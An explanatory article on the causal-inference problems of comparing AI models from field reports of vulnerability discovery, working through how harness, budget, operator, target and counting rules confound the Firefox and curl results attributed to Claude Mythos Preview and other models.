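# Comparing AI models from field reports: causal inference when code, harness, budget and operator all differ

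## What a field report measures, and what comparing two models requires

A field report is a published account of what an AI model did in real use, where no experimenter controlled the conditions. Much of the public evidence about what current models can do comes from field reports, and some of the most discussed are about finding security flaws in software.

Two reports from 2026 seem to conflict. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits that model, which the AI company Anthropic gave to selected partners in April, with finding 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in a single Firefox release. In May, Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, received a scan of curl's code made with the same model. He checked the results and, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reported one confirmed, low-severity vulnerability and concluded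 that the excitement about the model had been mostly marketing.

Both reports are about the same model, so the gap between 271 and 1 must come from the code, the software around the model, the budget, the people or the way of counting. If those can change a result that much with the same model, then comparing reports on two different models reveals little about the models until someone has accounted for everything else that differs.

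### Vulnerabilities, CVEs, triage and harnesses

A vulnerability is a weakness in software that an attacker could use, but official definitions vary. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes one definition that covers any mistake causing unintended behaviour and another that requires a weakness someone could exploit or trigger. Many arguments over vulnerability counts arise from that difference, because large programs contain many bugs that no attacker could use. Finding a vulnerability is a separate skill from writing an exploit, which is a working attack that uses it. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, assesses the two skills separately and judges the evidence for a leap to be much stronger for exploits than for discovery.

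A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Each identifier is meant to refer to one specific flaw, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*. The program's *CVE Counting Rules* are used to decide what counts as one flaw, since a single report may combine several flaws and two reports may describe the same one. Mozilla groups the bugs its own staff find, so three identifiers cover 316 bugs in the Firefox release in question. Mozilla notes that some other browser makers assign no identifiers to flaws they find themselves.

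Triage means checking reported flaws to decide which are real and how serious they are. For some kinds of flaw, a machine does most of this. For example, a tool such as AddressSanitizer detects the error when a test case makes the program read or write memory it should not touch. For other kinds, people have to debate each report. The curl scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team accepted only one after reviewing them.

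The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools and instructions, lets it run tests and filters its output. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the fairly simple harness that its authors used at Anthropic. It places the program under test and its source code in a container cut off from the internet. The model first rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies of the model then work on separate files, starting with the most promising. Each copy's prompt is essentially a request to find a vulnerability, and the copy can run the program to test its suspicions. A final copy reads the resulting reports and discards the trivial ones.

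### The yield of a search

The yield is the number of valid findings a search produces on a target. It depends on at least six things:

Y = f(M, H, B, O, T, C)

- M is the model, meaning the exact version and its settings. Some of the disagreement over whether Mythos Preview beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 arose, Epoch AI found, because some tests used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and others the stronger version that partners received.
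- H is the harness.
- B is the budget: tokens, money, machine time and number of attempts. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on about a thousand runs against the operating system OpenBSD. The run that found the most serious bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.
- O is the operator, the person or team that picks the targets, writes the prompts and checks the results. Mozilla's engineers watched early runs in a terminal and adjusted the prompts before they scaled up. Stenberg never touched the model; someone else ran the scan and sent him a report.
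- T is the target, the exact version of the code. Its size and age matter, and so does whatever earlier searches removed from it. Several AI tools had already gone over curl.
- C is the counting rule: whether the total refers to raw reports, confirmed bugs, CVEs or only flaws above some severity, and who decides.

These effects may not be additive. A larger budget may help one model a great deal but barely help another that keeps returning to the same idea. Luck also affects the result, so Y is better treated as the average over many repetitions of the same search. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) argues that a claim that one harness beats another on a benchmark depends on whether switching harnesses changes the score by more than an unchanged rerun does. Field reports, however, almost always describe a single run.

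### Potential outcomes and selection

Statisticians describe what is missing using potential outcomes, a notation that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin brought into wide use from the 1970s (Scott Cunningham, *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*). Each unit has one potential outcome for each treatment it might receive, and the causal effect is the difference between them. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models, where Y(a) is the outcome if a system were set to option a.

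Suppose an operator could use either of two models, P or Q, on the same project. Y(P) is the yield with P and Y(Q) is the yield with Q, when the harness, budget, operator, target and counting rule are the same. The effect of replacing P with Q on that project is Y(Q) − Y(P). A field report gives only one of these yields, and the other is an unobserved counterfactual.

For Firefox, the unobserved number is how many of the 271 bugs Mozilla's pipeline would have found in the same weeks with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. For curl, it is how many flaws an older model would have found in the code as it stood in May. That number could well be zero, though we can't tell from Stenberg's total. If it is zero, the one flaw the newer model found would count in its favour.

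Collecting many reports and comparing averages does not solve this problem, because people choose which model to use on which job. Cunningham gives the example of a hospital ward where patients on ventilators die more often than other patients because doctors put the sickest on ventilators. Frauen and colleagues point out that if a company sends its harder queries to its larger model, that model can look worse in the logs even when it would do better than the smaller one on every query.

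To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are twenty projects, ten "fresh" (no AI has searched them) and ten "combed" (several have). P would find 20 flaws in each fresh project and 2 in each combed one. Q would find 30 and 3, which is 50% more in both cases. But P came out first, and its users ran it on eight fresh projects and two combed ones, which left two fresh and eight combed for Q.

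| Projects | Average yield with P | Average yield with Q |
|---|---|---|
| The ten searched with P | 16.4 (observed) | 24.6 (not observed) |
| The ten searched with Q | 5.6 (not observed) | 8.4 (observed) |

Anyone reading the published reports sees 16.4 for P and 8.4 for Q, and concludes that Q is about half as good. The raw difference, Q minus P, is −8.0, and it splits exactly into two parts:

−8.0 = (8.4 − 5.6) + (5.6 − 16.4) = 2.8 − 10.8

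The 2.8 is the model effect on the projects that got Q. The −10.8 is the selection effect, which is how much less P would have found on Q's projects than on its own projects. Both are calculated from the 5.6, which no report contains.

The state of the code is a confounder in this example because it differs along with the model and also affects the result. The size of the model effect also depends on the code. Q finds 50% more flaws than P on both sets of projects, but that is 2.8 more per project on Q's projects and 8.2 more on P's, so "how many more flaws does Q find?" can only be answered for specified code. Publishing more reports of the same kind would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the −8.0 difference, which is not the effect of the model.

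### Three different comparisons

Even if we knew every counterfactual outcome, "is Q better than P?" could mean several things. The exact quantity a comparison is meant to estimate is called its estimand, and reports about models tend to mix three estimands.

The fixed-harness effect is the change in yield when someone swaps the model inside one harness and leaves the rest alone. The best-harness difference lets each model work in whatever harness suits it best, at equal budgets. The whole-system difference compares one model with its harness, budget and operator against another model with its own. Suppose P and Q search the same code and produce these (again invented) yields:

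| Model | Lean harness | Guided harness | Guided harness, ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 22 | 35 |
| Q | 12 | 30 | 44 |

In the lean harness, P wins by 8. With each model in its best harness at the ordinary budget, Q wins by 8, 30 to 22. If a large company runs P in the guided harness with ten times the budget while a volunteer runs Q in the lean one, the published totals are 35 and 12, and P wins by 23. All three results are correct, but the last is the kind a field report usually contains, and it is the least informative about the models.

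The ranking of real models can also depend on the harness. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in several harnesses on the same tasks, including 63 difficult command-line jobs from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4. In the harness OpenHands, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In a leaner harness called PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. The fixed-harness effect is therefore 8 percentage points in Claude's favour in OpenHands and 30 in GPT's favour in PI. GPT leads by 38 to 36 when each model runs in its best harness, and by 35 to 31 when each runs in its own vendor's harness. Li and colleagues scored only one final run per task, so a gap of two tasks might disappear if the runs were repeated, but the swing between OpenHands and PI is much harder to attribute to chance.

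Their transcripts suggest how a harness can favour one model. PI's command shell has no default time limit, so a command that hangs can leave the model waiting with no error to react to. GPT largely avoids this problem by setting its own limits on most commands. OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action, and 48 of the 55 runs it cut short were by another model, Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command without a required part.

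Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters in general. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks, among leading models of similar ability, the harness often moves scores at least as much as the model does. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that across many benchmarks, the spread between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the spread between the best and worst harness. These results conflict less than they seem to, because including weak models widens the spread across models, whereas Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to close rivals. The Harbor analysis also gives each harness one average effect, so a harness that raises one model's score by ten points and lowers another's by ten would appear to have no effect. Most field reports are used to compare two leading models, and for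 that purpose the warning from Zhang and colleagues seems more relevant.

When a team estimates the best-harness difference by trying many harnesses and reporting each model's top score, part of that score is luck, and the model that got more tries gains more from it. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tests ten models with each of seven harnesses, deals with this by choosing the harness on some tasks and measuring the gain on others. Field reports have no equivalent, because operators adjust their harness until it finds bugs in the code they care about and then publish those bugs.

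### Why evaluators use field evidence anyway

A benchmark with fixed tasks and known answers seems better than a field report for comparing models, but one problem is saturation. Leading models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. Carlini and colleagues turned to real software partly because Mythos Preview had mostly saturated their security benchmarks.

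Their other reason was that a benchmark built from old vulnerabilities has published solutions, which a model may have read in training. A flaw that nobody has yet discovered can't have been in the training data.

The saturation argument has since weakened a little. Later in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on several security tests, so those tests can still distinguish between models. But most of them measure exploitation. In June, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. The closest was a private Anthropic test that also scores exploitation.

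Triage can establish, often with great confidence, that a flaw reported in a real target is genuine. When Carlini's team sent Mozilla 112 bugs found with the older Opus 4.6, all of them held up. But no one knows how many flaws the target's code contains, so no one can say what share a model found. A short list may mean that the model missed many flaws or that there were few left to find.

### Quasi-experiments and randomised comparisons

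A quasi-experiment estimates the effect of something the researcher did not assign at random. It compares groups that formed for other reasons and depends on a stated assumption under which those reasons do not bias the comparison. For example, a paperwork delay might give one project access to a model a month after another. If the delay had nothing to do with the state of their code, the later project shows roughly what would have happened to the earlier one during that month without the model. A single field report is not a quasi-experiment because it has no comparison group, and usually nobody has stated the assumption needed to interpret its number as an effect.

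Random assignment removes the need for most of that argument. An evaluator would list a set of projects, freeze each at an exact version, and choose at random whether P or Q searches it, using the same harness and budget. Reviewers would triage all the reports under one counting rule, without knowing which model wrote each. In the twenty-project example, it would be sensible to randomize separately within the fresh and combed groups, so that each model gets five projects from each group. P then averages 11 flaws per project and Q 16.5, and the difference of 5.5 is the true average effect over all twenty projects.

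Unlike patients, code can be copied, so both models can search the same frozen version of each project. The evaluator then sees something close to both potential outcomes for every project, as long as neither search affects the other's results. Fixes made after P's search must stay out of Q's copy, and a reviewer who has just read P's report will recognise the same flaw faster in Q's.

People are harder to copy than code, and their judgement is often part of the outcome. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give a method for comparing models when users choose their own model and also judge its output. The evaluator first runs a small experiment that assigns models at random, to learn how users score a given output in a given context. The evaluator then replays each model on stored contexts, applies that scoring rule to the outputs and averages the scores. Jin and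 Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the replay are enough for this estimate, under assumptions that they list. A log of ordinary use can make the estimate more precise, but a log of any size cannot replace the experiment.

One of those assumptions limits how far the result applies to bug hunting. It requires the user to influence the output only through the recorded input, in a single round. An unattended search from a fixed prompt might meet this requirement, but a search does not if engineers read the early results and rewrite the prompts, as Mozilla's did at first. The output then depends partly on the engineers' skill, which a replay with another model would leave out.

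## Before-and-after counts on one code base: Firefox in 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both searched Firefox for vulnerabilities within a few months, but their counts aren't a fair comparison of the models, because different people ran the two searches, with different harnesses and probably different budgets. In March 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla announced that Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities. In April, Mozilla announced that Mythos Preview had found 271. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* compared the counts and reported that the newer model had found more than twelve times as many.

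### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

The first search grew out of a benchmark. By late 2025, an earlier model, Opus 4.5, could do almost every task in CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, so Anthropic assembled a harder set from old Firefox CVEs. Opus 4.6 reproduced many of them, but its training data might have included them, so the researchers had it search the current version of Firefox for new flaws. They started with the JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Within twenty minutes the model reported a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has released. While the researchers checked and filed that report, the model produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

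In two weeks the team scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla classed 22 as vulnerabilities: 14 high-severity, 7 moderate and 1 low, according to Vulners' *Anthropic Finds 22 Firefox Vulnerabilities Using Claude Opus 4.6 AI Model*. The other 90 were ordinary bugs. Some were failures of the code's internal checks, which Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* describes as overlapping with the bugs fuzzing usually finds. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs until something breaks.

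Mozilla's engineers had earlier asked GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read risky code and point out flaws, but the models produced too many false alarms to use this way at scale. After fixing the first bugs Anthropic reported in February, the engineers built a harness on top of their fuzzing infrastructure that let a model write and run test cases. They first used it with Opus 4.6 in small experiments to find sandbox escapes, which are flaws that let an attacker break out of the restricted process where Firefox handles a web page.

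When that worked, the engineers ran many searches in parallel, each on one file, and connected them to Mozilla's systems for removing duplicates, triaging bugs and shipping fixes. They later put an early version of Mythos Preview into this pipeline. It found 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, of which 180 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla attributes the progress of those months both to more capable models and to much better techniques for steering them, scaling them up and filtering their output.

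### The ratio of 271 to 22

The overall ratio is 12.3 (271 to 22). It is 12.9 for high-severity flaws (180 to 14), 11.4 for moderate ones (80 to 7) and 11 for low ones (11 to 1), though that last ratio depends on a single bug. The ratio hardly varies with severity, so Mozilla can't have reached the larger total by padding it with trivial bugs. A self-described Firefox developer on the forum Hacker News agreed that many of the 271 could not be exploited, but wrote that Mozilla had applied the same generous standard for years.

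The unit of counting matters much more. Mozilla gave each of the 22 flaws Anthropic reported its own CVE, as it does with outside reports, but it put the 271 Mythos Preview flaws into group entries with other internal finds. Mythos Preview therefore has at most 3 CVEs, and Opus 4.6 leads by about seven to one. Counting all 112 of Anthropic's reports against the 271 would put Mythos Preview ahead by only 2.4 to 1. The usual comparison, 22 to 271, is the fairest of these because both numbers count individual bugs that Mozilla considered security problems.

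The table lists what changed along with the model, and which way each change probably moves the ratio.

| What changed | Search with Opus 4.6 | Search with Mythos Preview | Probable effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Anthropic's researchers, new to the code | Mozilla's own security engineers | Raises it |
| Harness | Anthropic's | Mozilla's, after weeks of tuning with Opus 4.6 | Raises it |
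| Files covered | Nearly 6,000 C++ files | Files and functions that staff and automated signals picked out; no total published | Unclear |
| Flaws sought | Mostly crashes, starting in the JavaScript engine | Crashes, with a deliberate search for sandbox escapes | Raises it |
| Duration | Two weeks | Not published | Probably raises it |
| Staff | A small team, plus Mozilla's triage | Over 100 people contributed code to the wider effort | Raises it |
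| Firefox version | Code before the fixes in version 148 | Code before the fixes in version 150 | Small, either way |
| Flaws already removed | None by a search of this kind | Anthropic's 22 and dozens more | Lowers it |
| Version of the model | Opus 4.6 | An early Mythos Preview | Lowers it, if the later version was stronger |

Staff numbers affect the ratio because the 271 bugs include only those that Mozilla had time to check and fix. The developer on Hacker News vaguely remembered raw findings numbering in the mid-thousands, of which the 271 were a small validated part. With fewer people, Mozilla would have shipped fewer fixes in that release, whichever model it used.

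Mozilla's engineers tuned their harness's prompts and logic on Opus 4.6, then used the harness with the newer model, Mythos Preview. That gives Mythos Preview an advantage over Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's search, which had no such harness. But if both models ran in Mozilla's harness, the tuning might favour Opus 4.6.

### Opus 4.6 in Mozilla's harness

In the comments under LWN's *Firefox* (2026), a former AI researcher objected that Mozilla had not compared the 271 with a run of Opus 4.6 in the same setup. Another reader replied that the 22 were the baseline, and that Firefox's developers were improving their software, not doing academic research. That reply is reasonable for someone deciding whether to scan their own code, but it doesn't resolve the objection for someone comparing the models.

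Let N be the missing count for Firefox: what Opus 4.6 would have found in Mozilla's pipeline under the same conditions as Mythos Preview. Then

271/22 = (271/N) × (N/22)

The first factor, 271/N, is the fixed-harness effect. The second, N/22, is the bias, because it compares Opus 4.6 with itself under two sets of conditions. The bias can be split further:

N/22 = b(harness) × b(operator) × b(budget) × b(scope) × b(depletion)

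Each b is the factor by which the yield of Opus 4.6 changes when one condition switches from Anthropic's version to Mozilla's. Scope covers the files searched and the kinds of flaw sought, and depletion is the effect of earlier searches having removed some flaws. The product is exact if the conditions switch one at a time in a fixed order. Another order could change the individual factors, since a better harness may make extra budget more useful, but not N.

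If N were 22, the model effect would be the full 12.3. If N were 100, it would be 2.7, and if N were 271, there would be no model effect.

Mozilla does not seem to have published a count for Opus 4.6 in its harness. Its May account calls the number of vulnerabilities from those runs "impressive" but does not give the number. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) reports "dozens of additional vulnerabilities" after Anthropic's first batch but does not name the model that found them. Even an exact count would only approximate N, because the early runs were small and searched an earlier version of the code. Anthropic ran both models on the same known flaws in Firefox 147, but the results summary, *Firefox 147*, shows that Anthropic scored how well they exploited those flaws, not how many new ones they could find.

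### The monthly series

Mozilla also published the number of security fixes it shipped each month. It was between about 20 and 30 throughout 2025, rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and reached 423 in April. This makes it possible to treat the case as an interrupted time series. In that method, the analyst uses the months before a change to predict what would have happened without it, and takes the gap between prediction and result as the effect. A common version fits this equation:

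Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + eₜ

Yₜ is the number of fixes in month t, T is the month of the change, and Dₜ is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. β₀ and β₁ describe the earlier level and trend, β₂ is the immediate jump, β₃ is the change in trend, and eₜ is random variation. This comparison is better than a single ratio because a rise that was already under way shows up in β₁, so the analyst does not mistake it for an effect of the change.

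Chance cannot explain the jump. If fixes arrived independently at an average of 25 a month, the count would typically vary by about 5, but April's count was almost 400 above the average. It is harder to determine what caused the jump.

The series contains two changes close together. April's total is about 17 times the 25 expected from the 2025 baseline. That ratio estimates the combined effect of everything that happened in 2026, including Anthropic's first search, the new pipeline and any rise in outside reports. April's total is about 6.5 times the 65 expected from the February and March baseline, which is closer to the effect of switching models. But two months are too few to establish a trend. The February and March totals were similar, which suggests that fixes had levelled off before Mythos Preview arrived. They would also be similar if Mozilla was still building the pipeline in March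 and first ran it at full scale in April.

The series Mozilla published in May ends with April, so it includes only one month after the switch. One month is not enough to estimate β₂ and β₃ separately, so the data could reflect either a lasting change or a burst while Mozilla cleared a backlog.

The dates are also slightly uncertain. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reports Claude Opus 4.6 Discovered 22 New Vulnerabilities in Mozilla Firefox* (2026) places the two-week scan in January, but Anthropic's chart puts the 22 flaws in February, perhaps because it uses the date of the report. Mozilla's series uses the date of the fix, so a bug that Opus 4.6 found in late March could appear in April's total, alongside the bugs from Mythos Preview.

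An interrupted time series assumes that nothing else affecting the count changed at the same time. In April, Mozilla had a new model, a mature pipeline and an unusually large group of engineers working on fixes, so the monthly series alone cannot separate their effects.

### Fuzzing and outside reports as negative controls

A negative control is an outcome that shares the treatment's confounders but that the treatment should not affect. If an analyst suspects that a new drug looks good only because healthier people take it, they can check whether the drug's users also have fewer accidents, which the drug could not prevent. If so, something other than the drug explains that difference.

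For Firefox, the natural candidates are the security bugs that Mozilla's AI pipeline did not find. Mozilla's breakdown of the 423 fixes in April makes it possible to count them. It divides 111 of the fixes "roughly" into thirds, so three of these numbers are approximate:

| Source of the fixes in April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview in Mozilla's pipeline, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview in Mozilla's pipeline, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
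| Other models in Mozilla's pipeline | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| Outside reports | 41 |

The last two rows add up to about 78 fixes. In April 2025, Mozilla shipped 31 security fixes from all sources, according to TechCrunch's *How Anthropic’s Mythos has rewritten Firefox’s approach to cybersecurity*. Fixes for bugs found outside the pipeline were therefore at least 2.5 times as numerous as a year before. Something besides the pipeline, such as more staff time for fixes or more interest from researchers, raised the count. But total fixes rose by a factor of 13.6, so these causes account for only part of the increase.

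Both controls are imperfect. Outside researchers use AI too, and the newsletter mentions a growing volume of AI-assisted reports. Few outsiders had Mythos Preview in April, so outside reports might serve as a control for that model, though not for AI in general. Mozilla was also changing its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reports, to favour novel and high-impact research. This could change the number of reports regardless of which models people use.

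Fuzzing has the opposite problem, since the pipeline can raise or lower its count. If a model finds a bug first, the bug won't count towards fuzzing later. But a model's finding can also lead people to more bugs. A developer on Hacker News who maintains a tool for checking Firefox's code described extending it after Claude reported a kind of flaw that it had missed. The extended tool found several more cases, though the developer did not know whether anyone could trigger them. Such bugs would count towards "other techniques" even though a model had prompted the search.

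These controls still provide evidence about the pipeline. A general push on security at Mozilla should have raised all the categories by similar amounts, but the bugs from the pipeline rose far more. The controls can't separate the model's effect from the harness's, because Mythos Preview found its bugs inside the pipeline.

The row for other models is more useful for that purpose. In April, Mythos Preview accounted for about 308 fixes and other models in the same pipeline for about 37, a ratio of 8.3. The harness and most of the staff were the same. The budget probably differed, because Mozilla had good reason to spend most of its machine time on the new model. If two models could both find a bug, the credit may also have depended on which one found it first.

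A longer window gives a smaller ratio. Mozilla shipped 120 to 140 fixes across February and March. Ordinary sources at the 2025 rate would account for 40 to 60 of them, and Anthropic's search for another 22. That leaves roughly 40 to 80, which fits the "dozens" in the newsletter. Adding April's 37 gives about 75 to 115 flaws found by other models in Mozilla's pipeline, compared with 308 found by Mythos Preview, for a ratio of about 2.7 to 4.1. The ratio would be higher if outside reports and fuzzing finds had already increased by February, since other models would then have found fewer of those bugs. These estimates are rough and do not correct for budget, but they show how much the twelvefold ratio depends on using Anthropic's first search as the baseline.

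### How much bias would explain a twelvefold ratio?

For the model effect to be zero, N would have to be 271, and the bias factors would have to multiply to 12.3. Only three factors of about 2.3 each would be enough. The combinations below are invented to show how much of the ratio would remain attributable to the model in each case.

| Harness and operator | Budget | Scope | Depletion | Total bias | Model effect that remains |
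|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 12 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 5.7 |

A depletion factor of 0.8 means earlier searches had removed a fifth of the flaws Opus 4.6 could otherwise have found, so the other factors have to be larger to explain the same ratio.

Epidemiologists have a standard way to ask how strong an unmeasured confounder must be to explain away a result. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced the E-value for this purpose in 2017. For an observed ratio R above 1,

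E = R + √(R(R − 1))

With R = 12.3, E is about 24. In a study of many patients, a confounder could produce that ratio on its own only if it were about 24 times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones and also made the outcome about 24 times as likely. A result with an E-value that high would normally seem very secure.

For Firefox the number is misleading, as the formula behind it shows. If a confounder is A times as common with the treatment as without it, and multiplies the outcome by G, the largest ratio it can create is

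A × G / (A + G − 1)

The E-value of 24 assumes that A and G are equal. But all of the Mythos Preview search used Mozilla's pipeline and none of Anthropic's search with Opus 4.6 did, so A is infinite and the formula reduces to G. A confounder that multiplies the yield by 12.3 is then enough to explain the whole difference, and that confounder can be the harness, operator, budget and scope combined. The table of bias factors is therefore a better guide than the E-value.

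Some of the factors in the table are easy to believe. In the coding tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 solved 1.9 times as many tasks in one harness as in another. Mozilla's search for sandbox escapes also opened up a class of bugs that fuzzing rarely reaches. Its rules let the model modify Firefox's code inside the restricted process, to imitate an attacker who already controlled that process. The budget factor is harder to judge. One commenter on Hacker News had read that Anthropic was giving open-source projects unmetered use of Mythos Preview. If that applied to Mozilla, the budget factor could be large, though probably smaller than the increase in spending, because repeated searches tend to find the same bugs.

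A bias of 12 between Anthropic's search and Mozilla's is therefore possible, but the order of events inside Mozilla makes a model effect of zero unlikely. Mozilla says it built the pipeline early and could easily swap models in it. If the pipeline and the staff were responsible for nearly all of the surge, it should have begun while Opus 4.6 was running in the pipeline, but fixes stayed between 60 and 70 a month until Mythos Preview arrived. For the model to have made no difference, Mozilla would also have to have scaled up its searches several times over just when it switched models. That is possible, since a promising new model is a good reason to spend more, but Opus 4.6 would then have had to do equally well with the extra budget.

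Testimony from developers also points to a model effect, although it is weaker evidence. A Hacker News commenter who works on Firefox's JavaScript engine asked why nobody had been reporting bugs like these if Opus 4.6 could find them, since Mozilla pays for such reports. The same developer had asked Opus to find similar problems elsewhere in the code. It flagged a possible one but stopped after twenty minutes without producing a test case. But this developer had never used Mythos Preview directly and had no part in writing the prompts, and another commenter reported that Opus could set up a harness, find bugs and write test cases for them.

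The developer suspected that the gap in ability was small, and that Mythos Preview was better at getting through every step without a mistake. A small gap of this kind could produce a large gap in counts. Suppose that finding a bug takes five steps, and a model must get all of them right. A model that succeeds at each step 60% of the time will complete 8% of its attempts, and one that succeeds 80% of the time will complete 33%. The second model is one third more reliable at each step, but it finds about four times as many bugs in the same number of attempts. So even a correct estimate of the model's effect on yield would not directly measure how much more capable the model is.

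Mythos Preview probably found more flaws than Opus 4.6 would have in its place, and a factor of about three or four fits the public numbers better than twelve. The true factor might be lower if Mozilla spent much more on the new model. It might also be higher on code that no AI had searched, because Opus 4.6 had already removed some of the easier flaws from Firefox.

### GPT-6 Cyber and the change in Mozilla's advisories

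A third search raised the same problem in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model for finding exploitable vulnerabilities, available to approved security customers. OpenAI said the model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated them high severity and that OpenAI's researchers prepared repeatable tests and sent Mozilla suggested fixes.

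Since these flaws were of high severity, the matching number for Mythos Preview is 180, not 271, and GPT-6 Cyber found less than half as many. But OpenAI searched Firefox as an outsider, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's search found 14 high-severity flaws, and GPT-6 Cyber found almost six times as many. *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber网络安全模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, notes that earlier AI models had already checked Firefox before GPT-6 Cyber searched it. Those checks lowered GPT-6 Cyber's count, so neither ratio measures the model alone.

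The 81 flaws show that earlier searches of Firefox missed some flaws or that later code changes introduced new ones. Deciding between these explanations would require tracing when each flaw entered the code. The same article reports that the model also showed 30 known issues to be more serious than previously assessed. Reclassifying known issues can raise the number of high-severity flaws without any new discoveries, so a fair comparison should not add those 30 to the 81.

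By then Mozilla had also changed its counting rule. In October, *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (Mozilla, 2026) announced that Mozilla would stop grouping memory-safety flaws found by its own staff into one CVE and would publish a separate advisory for each bug. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla was anticipating a possible change to the CVE rules, and warn that CVE counts alone do not reliably measure security.

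The 316 internal bugs in Firefox 150 had three CVEs under the old rule. With one CVE per bug, they would have had 316 for the same work by the same models. A monthly plot of Firefox's CVEs will therefore jump in autumn 2026 even if the number of bugs does not change. A comparison across that date has to count the individual bugs listed under the old group entries.

Mozilla's faster release schedule, which began in September, also complicates the monthly totals. Fixes now reach users sooner, so the months around the switch can include fixes that would otherwise have appeared later. An analyst comparing models across that period would do better to date each bug by when someone reported it than by when Mozilla shipped the fix.

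## Successive scans of the same code by different systems: curl

Earlier AI searches had removed only dozens of flaws from Firefox, a very large program, so they probably had a modest effect on later counts. curl is much smaller, at about 176,000 lines of C, and AI tools had been searching it for most of a year when Mythos Preview scanned it. Other systems scanned it through 2026, and the same small team of maintainers judged their reports. The curl record therefore shows how much a system's count can depend on which systems searched the code before it.

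### The record from autumn 2025 to November 2026

AISLE, a company whose AI product searches code for vulnerabilities, began scanning curl in autumn 2025. By AISLE's count, that first round produced 24 changes to the code and five CVEs, and curl's maintainers began using the tool in February 2026. Two other AI tools, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security, also scanned the code. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* credits the three tools with prompting 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more CVEs.

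The report from Mythos Preview arrived on May 6. The person who ran the scan had several copies of the model read files in parallel, then checked each suspected flaw against the source again. Of the five vulnerabilities claimed, the maintainers confirmed one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes. The scan also found about twenty ordinary bugs, with very few false alarms.

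Other people then submitted many more reports. In late May, Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) put the rate at more than one security report a day, double that of 2025. The maintainers had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities for the next release. That release, in June, fixed 18 CVEs, a record for curl. AISLE (2026) attributed six of them to itself, three to the next most successful AI security firm, and one each to researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Paganini's *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (2026) described the 18 as additional to the vulnerability found with Mythos Preview, but curl had scheduled that one for the same release.

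The maintainers took July off from vulnerability reports. They expected a flood when they reopened on August 3, but Stenberg's weekly emails from August 2026 mention only seven reports in the first week. On August 24 he posted that Mythos could find nothing more and that Codex Security's list was empty. AISLE then ran its system, and the next day Stenberg posted a new score: Mythos 0, AISLE 29. Fort (2026) reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that six of AISLE's findings became low-severity CVEs in the September 2 release.

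Stenberg next asked AISLE for a full audit. In October, *curl 8.23.0* (Stenberg, 2026) announced fixes for 24 vulnerabilities, 18 of which AISLE attributes to the audit. That brought AISLE's total to 35, which *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) describes as more than any other group or individual has found in curl. In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects, sent the maintainers another 45 claims.

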